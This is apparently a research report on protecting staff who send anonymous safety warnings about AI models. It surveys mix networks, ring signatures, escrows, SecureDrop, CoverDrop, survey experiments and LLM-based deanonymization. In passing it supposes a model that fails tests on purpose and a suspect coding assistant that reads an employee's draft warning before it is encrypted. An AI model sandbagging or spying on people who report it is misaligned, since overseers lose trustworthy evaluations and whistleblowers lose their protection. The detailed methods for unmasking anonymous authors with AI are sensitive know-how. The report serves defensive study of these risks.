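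### The anonymity trilemma

Mixes delay messages, and dining-cryptographers networks use a lot of bandwidth because everyone transmits whenever anyone speaks. Tor reduces both the delay and the bandwidth use but gives weaker protection. Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of systems, none can combine strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth use against an attacker who can watch the whole network. At most two are possible together. "Strong" means that the attacker has only a negligible chance of doing better than guessing.

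A message can be hidden only among the messages that other people send between its departure and its delivery. Suppose the computers of the other 399 employees each send one dummy message a day, at random times. If the system delivers the researcher's warning within a minute, on average only 0.3 other messages are available to hide it. After an hour there are about 17, and after a day 399. Sending dummies every hour instead would provide 399 within the first hour, but would require 24 times as much traffic. The number of messages available is proportional to delay times traffic, so a system that reduces one must increase the other to hide the warning among as many messages.

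More real traffic also helps hide messages. In an example from Purdue University, a system that receives a million messages in a millisecond can hide any of them almost instantly, whereas a system that receives a few messages per second has difficulty even with a one-second delay. *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (Piotrowska, 2021) presents software for measuring these effects in three working mix networks, Elixxir, HOPR and Nym.

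The original proof left out systems whose users coordinate in advance, for example by sharing coin flips. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) shows that coordination can give better anonymity than the first result allowed, but does not remove the trade-off.

The trilemma is less of a problem for safety advice than for most communication. The advice is usually short, and five weeks before a release it can wait a day. An internal channel could therefore accept a long delay and use little bandwidth for dummy traffic.

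The calculation assumes that the attacker only watches, but a company can also interfere with its own network. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) describes an attacker who blocks everything a suspect sends and checks whether an expected message still arrives. If the eight are waiting for an answer from their anonymous adviser, they could disconnect one objector's laptop for an afternoon and see whether the answer still comes. Sending copies by several routes makes this attack harder but uses more bandwidth, and it would not help if every route started at the same laptop.

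### Proving that the sender is qualified

A warning that arrives through Tor could come from anyone. An ordinary digital signature would prove that an employee wrote it, but would also show which one. Cryptographers have devised several compromises, which differ in how far recipients can hold a sender to account.

Ring signatures provide the least accountability. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, gives the example of a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a story about the prime minister comes from inside the cabinet. The cabinet member signs the story in a way that names every minister as a possible signer. The journalist can verify that one of them signed it, but has at most a 1/r chance of identifying the signer in a ring of r people.

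The method relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute forwards but which only the holder of a secret key can reverse. Every ring member has one, and the public key describes it. For a ring of three, a valid signature consists of a starting value v and three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. Running each x forwards through its owner's function gives y₁, y₂ and y₃, which must satisfy

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

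Here ⊕ combines two strings of bits by the odd-or-even rule, and E is a scrambling function whose key comes from the message. If the researcher is member 2, they pick v, x₁ and x₃ at random, compute y₁ and y₃, and solve the equation for y₂. They then use their secret key to turn y₂ back into x₂. Someone without a secret key from the ring could not complete this last step. In the finished signature, x₂ looks as random as x₁ and x₃, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot tell which number was computed last.

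The researcher needs a list of colleagues' public keys but nobody's permission. A ring of all 400 staff proves that the writer works at the company, while a ring of the thirty who saw the test also proves that the writer saw it, but leaves fewer people to hide among. Most people do not manage signing keys, so the company would first have to issue them to everyone for some ordinary purpose. Rivest and colleagues also describe a ring of two, containing only the sender and the recipient. If the researcher used one to write to a lawyer, the lawyer would know who had signed but could not prove it to the eight, because the lawyer could have produced the same signature.

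Nobody can tell whether two ordinary ring signatures come from the same person, so one saboteur could send ten warnings that appear to come from ten colleagues. Linkable ring signatures fix this by adding a tag that repeats when the same key signs again. *Crypto-Book* (2014) uses them to admit people to Dissent groups without learning who they are. But the tag also gives the eight a way to find out who sent a warning. They could ask each of the thirty to sign a harmless sentence with the same ring. Twenty-nine people would clear themselves by producing a different tag, and the researcher who sent the warning would have to either produce the matching tag or refuse to sign.

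Anonymous credentials can limit how many messages a person sends. In one method, the company signs a fixed number of blinded tokens for each employee without seeing their serial numbers, as if signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The channel accepts each token once. When a message arrives, the company can tell that its token is genuine but not which employee received it. With one token per person per release, two warnings must come from two people, unless somebody has given a token away. The company must use the same signing key for everyone, because separate keys would let it trace each token to an employee.

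Group signatures allow the most accountability. A manager sets up the group and gives each member a key. The manager can identify who signed a message, but no one else can tell the members' signatures apart. Rivest and colleagues reject this method for their cabinet member because the prime minister may control the manager.

| Method | What happens to repeated messages | Who can identify the sender |
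|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | They look like messages from different people | Nobody |
| Linkable ring signature | Anyone can see that they share a signer | Anyone who gets the signer's key or can make every member sign again |
| Blinded tokens | They stop when the tokens run out | Nobody, if the company uses one signing key |
| Group signature | The manager can trace and expel the signer | The manager |

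If the company managed the group, the people the researcher fears most could find out who signed the warning. A regulator or an outside lawyer would be a better manager, but could still identify the researcher, and so would offer only confidentiality. If two out of three people had to agree to reveal the name, no one person could do it alone, but they would still need a rule for when to agree. A rule against malicious warnings is hard to apply to a warning that merely turned out to be wrong, and staff who know this may stay silent. Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford deliberately left unmasking out of Dissent because a majority might use it against a member whose messages are unpopular.

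For safety advice, the power to unmask senders probably does more harm than good. If a warning is false, the eight only have to repeat a test, and a limit on messages also restricts how many tests one person can waste. The case for unmasking is stronger when a message contains a threat, or when a false report could ruin the person it names.

### Escrow that waits for a second report

A person may be willing to speak only if somebody else does too. To reduce the disadvantage of going first, Ayres and Unkovic propose in *Information Escrows* that people deposit sensitive information with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions fixed in advance. For example, a complaint about sexual harassment might stay sealed until someone else accuses the same person.

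Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault. Most of the more than 200 college survivors it surveyed did not think reporting was worthwhile unless they knew the offender had other victims. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a design in which none of the nonprofit's employees can open a report, so a subpoena to the nonprofit would produce only unreadable data.

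The matching relies on a method called secret sharing, which hides a key in a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the line starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. One user's report contains the point (1, 10) and another's contains (2, 13). Either point alone is consistent with any key, because lines in every direction pass through it. Together they determine the line, whose height at step zero is the key, 7. The real system uses very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. Callisto's software derives the line from an identifier for the accused, such as a phone number or social media address, so two people who name the same person get points on the same line.

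Phone numbers are easy to guess, so the line also depends on a secret held on a separate key server. The server helps the user's browser compute the line without learning whom the user has named. After a match, outside lawyers receive the reports and contact each user separately. Attorney–client privilege protects what the lawyers read.

Safety concerns are harder to match than names. One employee might write that the model "fails tests on purpose" and another that "the network results look wrong", and an exact comparison would not match them. The channel could offer a fixed list of models and hazards, but a list will tend to miss dangers that nobody expected.

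Waiting for a match can also hold back the only warning. Suppose each of the thirty staff who saw the test would independently send an ordinary anonymous warning with a probability of 3%. The chance that at least one warning reaches the eight is 60%. If an escrow requires two warnings and people are no more willing to write than before, the chance falls to 23%. Each person's probability of writing would have to rise to between 6% and 7% to bring the chance back to 60%. An escrow could raise it that much if people keep quiet because they fear being alone, but a rule that released single reports a fortnight before launch would be safer.

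Somebody might also file a false report to find out whether a real one exists. Callisto reduces this risk by sending matches to lawyers instead of users and by admitting only people who have been invited. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (undated) proposes a protocol called WhoToo that hides the identities of both the accuser and the accused until enough reports match, and makes false accusations traceable. A powerful person could also coerce the escrow agent into revealing or suppressing reports. *Finding Safety in Numbers* (2018) therefore divides the agent's role among several independent parties, none of whom can open a report alone.

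### One message through SecureDrop

SecureDrop is open-source software that newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, maintains it. Suppose an outside organisation that passes safety advice to AI developers runs a copy, and the researcher decides to use it.

The researcher uses Tor Browser to open the organisation's SecureDrop page, an onion service reachable only through Tor. SecureDrop assigns a random codename, and the researcher types and submits the warning. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the server encrypts each submission as it is uploaded. In the traditional arrangement, a staff member carries the encrypted file on a storage device to a computer that never connects to the internet, and reads it there. SecureDrop's newer workstation separates receiving files from reading them on a single machine.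 Staff leave their reply on the server, and the researcher can return with the codename to read it and answer questions.

SecureDrop protects the sender well but can be slow. At the Guardian, reporters have no direct access to it, so a small team of more technical colleagues relays messages between them and their sources. Another weakness is that the server briefly handles the text before encrypting it. Newsrooms therefore keep the server on their own premises, where a cloud company cannot read the messages or hand them over.

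*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker et al., 2026) presents a replacement in which the sender's browser encrypts the message before it leaves the device. The source's device stores nothing between visits, and nobody can use a message to prove who wrote it. The protocol also reveals less to the server about who is collecting which messages. The paper supports these claims with mathematical proofs and an automated checking tool. The foundation planned to start building the protocol into SecureDrop in 2026.

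The new design depends on encryption code that a browser normally downloads from the server, which the sender is trying not to trust. A hacked server could supply code that copies the unencrypted text. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) describes WEBCAT, a project that would let the browser verify the code before running it.

Security audits have found faults that a proof of the protocol would not catch. 7ASecurity (2024) found three vulnerabilities in SecureDrop, all since fixed, and noted the danger of a journalist who is malicious or whose computer has been compromised. X41 D-Sec's *SecureDrop Audit Final Report* (2026) describes four vulnerabilities in the new application for journalists. The auditors also raised the severity rating of a problem that let potentially malicious files from different sources end up in the same virtual machine. The foundation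 fixed that problem too.

### One message through CoverDrop

SecureDrop requires the source to install Tor Browser, which is itself a clue to who the source is. For *CoverDrop*, Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022) held workshops with news organisations and concluded that sources had no secure way to make first contact. Many started with an insecure message and moved to SecureDrop later, when it might already be too late. *CoverDrop* puts the channel inside an ordinary news app and has every reader's phone send encrypted messages, nearly all of them dummies. The Guardian launched a version called Secure Messaging in June 2025, and *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

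The researcher opens the Guardian app, chooses a journalist and writes a short message. The app compresses the text and pads it to a fixed size, which leaves room for about 800 characters. It encrypts the message with the journalist's public key, then encrypts the result again for a server called the CoverNode. Every phone with the app holds a queue of eight encrypted dummy messages, and the real message replaces the first one. After the researcher closes the app, it waits for a random time, about ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. The app also sends two messages in this way for people who only use it to read the news.

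The CoverNode is a mix in the Guardian's offices. It removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages and adds new dummies so that every batch it publishes has the same size. The journalist's computer downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message, but succeeds only with those addressed to the journalist. The researcher's message includes a newly generated public key, which the journalist uses to encrypt the reply. The reply returns through the CoverNode in another fixed-size batch, which every reader's app downloads. The researcher enters a passphrase, and the app finds the one message it can open.

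In Hugenroth and colleagues' illustrative figures for an app with five million daily users, the CoverNode receives 850,000 messages an hour. Perhaps 100 of them are real, and the CoverNode holds each of those for about half an hour or less. An eavesdropper sees no difference between the researcher and any other reader.

Seizing the phone also does little to help an attacker, because every copy of the app contains an encrypted file of the same size, whether or not its owner has ever written to a journalist. A three-word passphrase is enough to protect the file on phones with a suitable security chip. The chip limits guessing to about one attempt per second, so trying every combination would take around 14,000 years. The scheme does not protect against an attacker who secretly copies the file twice and compares the versions.

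A company of 400 could adapt the design to an app that its staff already use. If each person opened the app twice a day and it sent two messages each time, the mix would receive 1,600 messages a day. If the mix waited for 400 messages before publishing them, it would publish about four times a day, which is fast enough for safety advice.

But the company could not safely run the mix itself. CoverDrop assumes that sources trust the news organisation, and anyone who holds the CoverNode's keys can tell which phones are sending real messages. An outside body would need to control the server. Alternatively, several bodies could each run a server and pass messages between them, as Hugenroth and colleagues suggest for future versions.

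CoverDrop also has no good defence yet against abuse. A single user can send threatening messages to journalists, and an attacker with many phones can flood the system. Hugenroth and colleagues are investigating blinded tokens and a way for journalists to have a sender blocked. The system doesn't prove that sources are who they say they are, either. The Guardian's journalists told Hugenroth and colleagues that sources rarely remain anonymous to the reporter, who may have to confirm, for instance, that a source works for the company in question. A ring signature could show that the source is one of the company's staff without revealing which one, although it might not fit in such a short message.

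### Content, devices and small groups

All these proofs concern how a message travels or who could have signed it. A reader could still narrow a ring of 400 possible signers to two if the text repeats the objection raised before the meeting. A source's behaviour could also expose them. *What is SecureDrop?*, a guide from the hacker magazine *2600*, which runs its own SecureDrop, warns sources that regularly checking the magazine's website or social media could draw attention to them.

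The proofs also assume that nothing on the sender's device is monitoring what they write. Hugenroth and colleagues say that CoverDrop offers only limited protection on a phone infected with spyware such as Pegasus, which can record the screen. An employer can legally do much the same by installing monitoring software on a company laptop. If the suspect model runs on that laptop as a coding assistant with access to its files, it may be able to read a draft before it is encrypted. Writing on a personal device that has never held work accounts is a simple precaution, and probably protects the researcher more than a better protocol would.

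In a small group, repeated messages can identify their author even if the channel itself is perfect. Suppose the researcher answers questions under a pseudonym, and the eight can rule out everyone who was offline when each message was sent. If half of the other 29 people who saw the test happen to be offline each time, about 15 of these colleagues remain possible authors after one message, about four after three, and on average fewer than one after five. Dummy messages prevent this only if people's devices keep sending them while their owners are asleep or on holiday, and CoverDrop sends them only when people use the app.

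## Experiments on speaking up and on being believed

An untraceable channel is useful only if staff send warnings through it and the executives act on them. Economists have run experiments in factories and laboratories on whether people report problems, and accounting researchers have tested whether auditors act on such reports. Most of these experiments concern harassment or fraud, so they are an imperfect guide to how people would treat a technical warning about an AI model.

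### Garment workers and random complaints

The best evidence that garbling encourages people to speak up comes from Bangladesh. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) telephoned 2,245 workers, about four fifths of them women, from two plants of a large clothing manufacturer outside working hours. Interviewers asked whether, in the past year, the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them.

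Interviewers asked about half the workers these questions directly and recorded their answers. For the rest, the survey system kept every yes but changed a random 20% of the noes to yeses. The interviewer first explained this to those workers and told them that at least one in every five answers would be recorded as a yes whatever people said.

The researchers can remove the noise from the total without knowing whose answers the system changed. Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers say yes. The system records those 60 and switches 188 of the 940 noes, which makes 248. If π is the share of noes that the system switches, the share of workers who really said yes is

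(recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

which here is (0.248 − 0.2)/0.8, or 6%. The formula cannot recover victims who stayed silent.

An individual record reveals much less. In the garbled group, an estimated 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment. At that rate, a supervisor who obtained one worker's record and saw a yes could be only about 29% sure that the worker had complained. As with random inspections, people who are already under suspicion get less protection.

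The table shows how much garbling increased reporting. The control group answered directly, after ordinary small talk, and also named their team and supervisor. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported in control group | Increase with garbling | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) | 1.5 to 7.4 points |
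| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) | 2.0 to 6.8 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) | 2.5 to 7.0 points |

The percentage increases are so large partly because hardly anyone in the control group said yes. In a group of about 400, 1.5% is six people. Comparing everyone who answered directly with everyone in the garbled groups gives a somewhat smaller increase, though reports of physical harassment still triple, from 1.9% to 5.7%.

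Boudreau and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of winning trust. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither had a clear effect, although not asking for the team may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment. Chatting may have discouraged men from reporting, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

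### Why the workers spoke

Workers may have responded to the reassuring script without understanding how the garbling worked. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers as having said no, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked both groups another sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups answered it alike, which suggests that the script had not simply made people more trusting. They do not consider the matter settled, and propose a trial with the same script in which only one answer in 100 has to be a yes.

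False complaints are harder to rule out, and the researchers assumed there were none. As a partial check, they looked at workers with at least eight years of schooling, who are eligible for promotion and so have more to gain if a supervisor is disgraced. Garbling did not have a consistently larger effect on these workers. But management was to receive only overall totals, so a lie could not have gotten anyone's supervisor removed. People have more reason to lie through a channel that can delay a product release.

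An older technique leaves the randomness to the respondent, who might roll a die in private and say yes on a 1 or a 2 regardless of the truth. Frightened people often ignore the die and say no. If all of them do, a yes reveals a real complaint. Garbling by the survey system avoids this problem, but workers have to trust the people who run the system. The interviewer heard the real answer, so in this respect the trial offered confidentiality and not anonymity. One interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers discarded all 101 of that person's interviews.

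The results also count against channels that wait for a second report. The researchers had garbled answers from about seven workers per team. They estimate that among teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did, compared with 17% for threats. An escrow that required two complaints about the same supervisor would have missed most cases. Safety warnings may be less isolated, since thirty people saw the network test.

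### Garbling among thirty people

The company could ask those thirty a yes-or-no question before every release, such as "Do you know of a test result that should delay this?" If the system independently changed each no to a yes with a probability of 20%, the eight would expect about six yeses, give or take two, when nobody had a concern. One real yes would raise the expected number by only 0.8, which the eight would not notice.

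Boudreau and colleagues used a more precise version, which fixes the number of switched answers in advance at two in every ten. With thirty people, the system would pick six and record their answers as yes whatever they say, so a seventh yes would prove that somebody has a real concern. If only the researcher has a concern, there is a one-in-five chance that the researcher is among the six and no seventh yes appears. If a seventh yes does appear, an attacker who saw every recorded answer would have seven suspects, and one who saw only the total would have thirty. Boudreau and colleagues warn that fixing the number gives less protection if the answers leak.

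A yes could trigger a repeat of the main safety tests, but it contains no advice, so the eight would not learn from it to disguise the network test as ordinary work.

### Whether recipients believe anonymous reports

One experiment that appeared to answer this question is no longer usable. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, reported that 83 experienced members of company audit committees had judged an allegation of false accounting by executives. The allegation varied in whether it was anonymous and in how far it threatened the member's own reputation. The paper suggested that an anonymous warning might be less effective than one from a known source.

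The journal retracted it in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton had generated the data and provided nothing to support their validity when asked. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Jacob Rose, his co-author on this paper, requested the retraction. The paper is therefore not evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

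Better evidence comes from Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*. Rose is the same person, but Hunton was not involved. In the study, 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit, the department that checks a company's own accounts and controls, judged anonymous reports of false accounting significantly less credible than signed ones.

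Guthrie and colleagues also varied how badly the allegation reflected on the auditors. In one version the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, for which internal audit is partly responsible. In the other the wrongdoer had got around the controls. The auditors found the first version less credible but allocated more resources to investigating it, perhaps because a serious weakness is worth checking for even if it probably does not exist. The eight might likewise doubt a warning that their own test was badly designed, but still investigate it. However, auditors investigate for a living, and these auditors were judging a written case and had no release date to protect.

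A conversation may make an anonymous source more believable. In *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015), participants read simulated exchanges between an investigator and an employee reporting financial wrongdoing. Two-way communication narrowed the gap in credibility between anonymous and identified employees. This is a reason to use channels such as SecureDrop that let the recipient reply, although each answer from the source also gives the eight another clue to who wrote the warning.

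### When protection encourages false reports

Protecting people who report can also make recipients less responsive. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider studied a laboratory game in which an employer could break the rules at a third party's expense, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could pay to investigate. In one version, the employer was then free to dismiss the employee. In another, anyone who filed a report was safe from dismissal, as under laws that require only a "reasonable belief" in wrongdoing.

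Employers wanted to replace unproductive employees anyway, so those employees had a selfish reason to report. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, calculated from the reporting rates.

| Employee | Protected? | Reports when the employer misbehaves | Reports when the employer does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | No | 76% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Less productive | Yes | 97% | 81% | 1.2 |
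| More productive | No | 64% | 14% | 4.6 |
| More productive | Yes | 89% | 38% | 2.3 |

Protection increased honest reports, but it increased false ones more. Prosecutors, who could not tell productive employees from unproductive ones, investigated 93% of reports without protection and 65% with it. Protection did not make employers misbehave less often. In the earlier example, the eight needed a ratio of about 2.1 to justify repeating the network test. A report from a protected but unproductive employee would be well below that, and one from a protected productive employee would barely reach it.

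Anonymity might avoid this problem. An unsigned warning does not protect its writer's job, because a company cannot promise to keep employing somebody whose name it does not know. Mechtenberg and colleagues also tested a version that protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour. This led to far fewer false reports and less misbehaviour than protecting everyone did. The rule would not suit safety advice, because a researcher who reports a worrying result in good faith may turn out to be wrong.

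The prosecutor's character mattered too. After the main game, participants could share money with a stranger. In the version of the main game that protected everyone who reported, prosecutors who offered the stranger half were about 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything. The prosecutors bore the cost of investigating, while a third party suffered most of the harm. Executives who must delay a release to protect the public are in roughly the same position.

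### Whether anonymous channels replace open ones

An anonymous channel could leave the eight worse informed if it attracts people who would otherwise have spoken openly. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, gave 90 evening MBA students three cases and analysed the answers of the 73 who correctly recalled who supervised the company's auditors. All the students could report under their own names to management or internal audit, and some could also use an anonymous hotline run by an independent company. They rated how likely they were to use each channel, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

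| Case | Tell management, no hotline | Tell management, hotline available | Use the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager inflates sales figures | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| A manager appears to be stealing | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| A consultant hides bad test results | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

Averaged over the three cases, the hotline reduced the intention to tell management from 5.6 to 4.8 and the intention to tell internal audit from 4.8 to about 4.0. The students rated each channel separately and could have used several, so the experiment does not show whether total reporting would rise or fall.

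The third case looks most like the researcher's, but the first two are the better guide. In the third, a member of the computer staff overhears consultants describe the tests of a new system as terrible, and the lead consultant later says that they went very well. The hotline barely reduced students' intention to tell management, and few wanted to use it. The drop could be smaller than in the first two cases by chance, but there is also a plausible reason. Telling management is fairly safe for the staff member because the consultant is not their boss, whereas the researcher has to fear management itself.

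These results show what people say they would do if a hotline worked. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes made test inquiries to real firms' hotlines and found twelve kinds of obstacle to reporting.

### Signed and anonymous peer review

Scientific peer review is closer to what the researcher wants to do, because reviewers examine technical work and recommend changes, usually without accusing anyone. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes a trial at the British Medical Journal. The journal sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one of them to be named to the paper's authors. Named reviewers scored 3.09 for quality on a five-point scale and anonymous reviewers scored 3.06, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups also did not differ significantly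 in their recommendations or in the time they took.

Naming did deter some reviewers, since 35% of those the journal asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. The journal therefore lost about one willing reviewer in six, a much smaller share than the nine in ten honest staff whom a signature requirement silenced in the earlier example. But a reviewer risks an author's resentment, and perhaps a harsh review in return, whereas the researcher risks losing a job.

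Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000), in *Open peer review*, found larger effects at the British Journal of Psychiatry. About three quarters of the reviewers they approached agreed to sign their reviews, and the trial randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by this group. The signed reviews were better and more courteous, took longer to write, and recommended publication more often. The extra care is a reason to have reviewers sign. The more favourable recommendations are harder to interpret, because reviewers who signed may have read the papers more fairly or may have hesitated to criticise them. The trial also excluded everyone who refused to sign, and they may be the people whose candour depends most on anonymity.

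In a second trial at the British Medical Journal, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on the journal's website. This did not significantly change the quality of the reviews, but those reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on each paper. More than half of the reviewers invited to the trial declined to take part.

The editors knew every reviewer's name in all of these trials, so even the "anonymous" reviews were only confidential. The editors also chose the reviewers for their expertise and could discount a careless report. The trials are therefore reasonable evidence for an intermediary who knows the advisers and passes on their comments without names. They do not show how the eight would treat technical advice from someone whose competence nobody can vouch for.

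### Testing a safety warning

A more direct experiment would send engineers at AI companies a technical warning about a model and vary what they know about its author. Some would see the author's name, some would see proof that an unnamed colleague wrote it, and some would see nothing about the author. The experiment would measure whether the engineers ran the test it suggested, which none of the experiments above did. Anonymity may matter less to engineers than to auditors, because a technical claim is often easier to check than an allegation of fraud.

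It is harder to measure whether a channel makes staff more willing to write. In Bangladesh, reporting of physical harassment rose from about 2% to about 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, an experiment needs about 375 people in each of two groups, and more if it garbles the answers. The company in the running example has only 400 staff, so several companies would have to take part.

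Such an experiment would also need a realistic attacker. The garment workers gave one-word answers to an outside interviewer, so their supervisors had no text to analyse, but the eight would have text. An experiment that promised staff anonymity without testing whether their writing could identify them could measure their trust in the channel, but not whether that trust was justified.

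## Tests of whether AI can unmask or harm an adviser

A language model could quickly compare the researcher's warning with years of email from everyone who might have written it. Since late 2025, researchers have measured how often such models can identify the author of an anonymous text, and how well rewriting the text prevents this. There is less evidence on whether an AI system might act against an adviser without being told to.

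### How a text identifies its author

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, compares habits such as sentence structure and the frequency of small words like "which" or "however" to judge whether two texts have the same author. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on large language models, says that PAN, a series of stylometry competitions, has used collections of around 100 authors. The internet has vastly more authors than that, but the researcher has only 399 colleagues to hide among.

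An author's knowledge can reveal more about their identity than their style does. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, points out that scientists describe their projects with specialist terms, unusual problems and distinctive contributions, so a description can identify a single paper. The researcher's warning could identify its author in the same way, because few people at the company will have asked whether a network test looks too much like an exam.

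Personal facts can identify someone when combined. Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender uniquely identify about 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films. Attacks like these needed either structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator, as Lermen and colleagues note, but language models can work from ordinary prose.

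### Experiments with language models

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. From the 125 interviews with scientists, Li had a language model pick out 24 that mentioned published work, and then had a model with web search look for the publications. It found the right publication in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the six involved a thesis, which has a single author and so identified the interviewee. Several people revealed little at first and became identifiable only through their answers to follow-up questions.

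When Li reported the problem, Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues ran a larger test on 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent with web access a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67% of the total (its recall), and wrongly named 25, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

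In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from a known person and looked for that person's account among about 89,000. A model summarized each account's posts as a short biography. Software converted the biographies into lists of numbers to measure their similarity to the person's LinkedIn profile, and kept the 100 closest accounts. One model chose the best match or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. By accepting only high scores, they found the accounts of 45% of 987 people, and 99% of the matches they accepted were correct. A method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1%.

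These people had not hidden who they were, and they probably revealed more than someone in hiding would. The same is true of the people in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which tested newer models on 822 invented interviews. Each interview was built from facts about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had a public web page. The best five of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. The models' confidence also helped to show which names were right. In the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models marked as high confidence.

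Real interviews were much harder to match to people. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's transcripts and could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. The true number of identifiable people may be higher, because nobody can confirm a match without strong public evidence.

The amount of text also affects how easily a model can identify someone. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. Interviewees in AgentDoxx speak about 800 words each, whereas a CoverDrop message has room for about 800 characters. A month of answers under one pseudonym gives a model far more evidence than one short warning.

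The eight executives would have one large advantage over the attackers in these experiments. They hold the staff's emails, test logs and meeting notes, so they would not need to search the web. Once a search returned a page that named the right person, Wen and Li's models identified that person 91% of the time, but even the best configuration found such a page for only 53% of interviews.

### Precision among a few suspects

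Lermen and colleagues needed very strong evidence to reach 99% precision because each person had about 89,000 possible matches. In a small group, a weak clue can be enough. Suppose the warning contains a phrase that its author always uses and that one in 20 other people also use. The likelihood ratio is then 20. The table shows what an attacker should conclude from this clue alone if all the suspects were equally likely beforehand.

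| Suspects | Chance for each suspect before the clue | Chance that a suspect who uses the phrase is the author | Likelihood ratio needed for 90% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the known objectors) | 50% | 95% | 9 |
| 8 (the executives, if one of them wrote it) | 12.5% | 74% | 63 |
| 30 (those who saw the test) | 3.3% | 41% | 261 |
| 400 (the whole company) | 0.25% | 4.8% | about 3,600 |
| 89,000 (the Hacker News accounts) | 0.001% | 0.02% | about 800,000 |

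A precision figure means little without the number of suspects, because a clue that is almost enough to decide between two people can be useless for searching the whole internet. Random guessing among eight people is right 12.5% of the time, so a tool that is right 90% of the time does better than chance. To be right 90% of the time among 89,000 people, it would need evidence about 13,000 times as strong as it needed among eight.

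Small groups also make careless accusations easier. An executive who punished a colleague on 74% certainty would be wrong about one time in four. Wen and Li found that when a model's search had found the right person but the model chose someone else, it usually named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

Most of these figures also assume that the author is somewhere among the suspects. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for cases where this is uncertain. Let π be the chance that the author is in the pool. When the author is there, the attacker names the right person with probability T and a wrong one with probability M. When the author is not there, the attacker still names somebody with probability F. Then

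precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 10%. If the author is certainly in the pool, precision is 91%. It falls to 77% if there is a 50% chance that the author is an outsider, and to 34% if that chance is 90%. Outside advisers who use the same channel therefore protect the staff, as long as the eight know that outsiders use it and the message contains nothing that only an employee could know.

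### Tracing employees with AI

The Decoder described a special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly uses to trace leaks. It works from documents and access records rather than writing style, but it would make stylometry more dangerous. If access records reduce 400 suspects to six, a stylistic clue previously too weak to use may be enough to pick one out.

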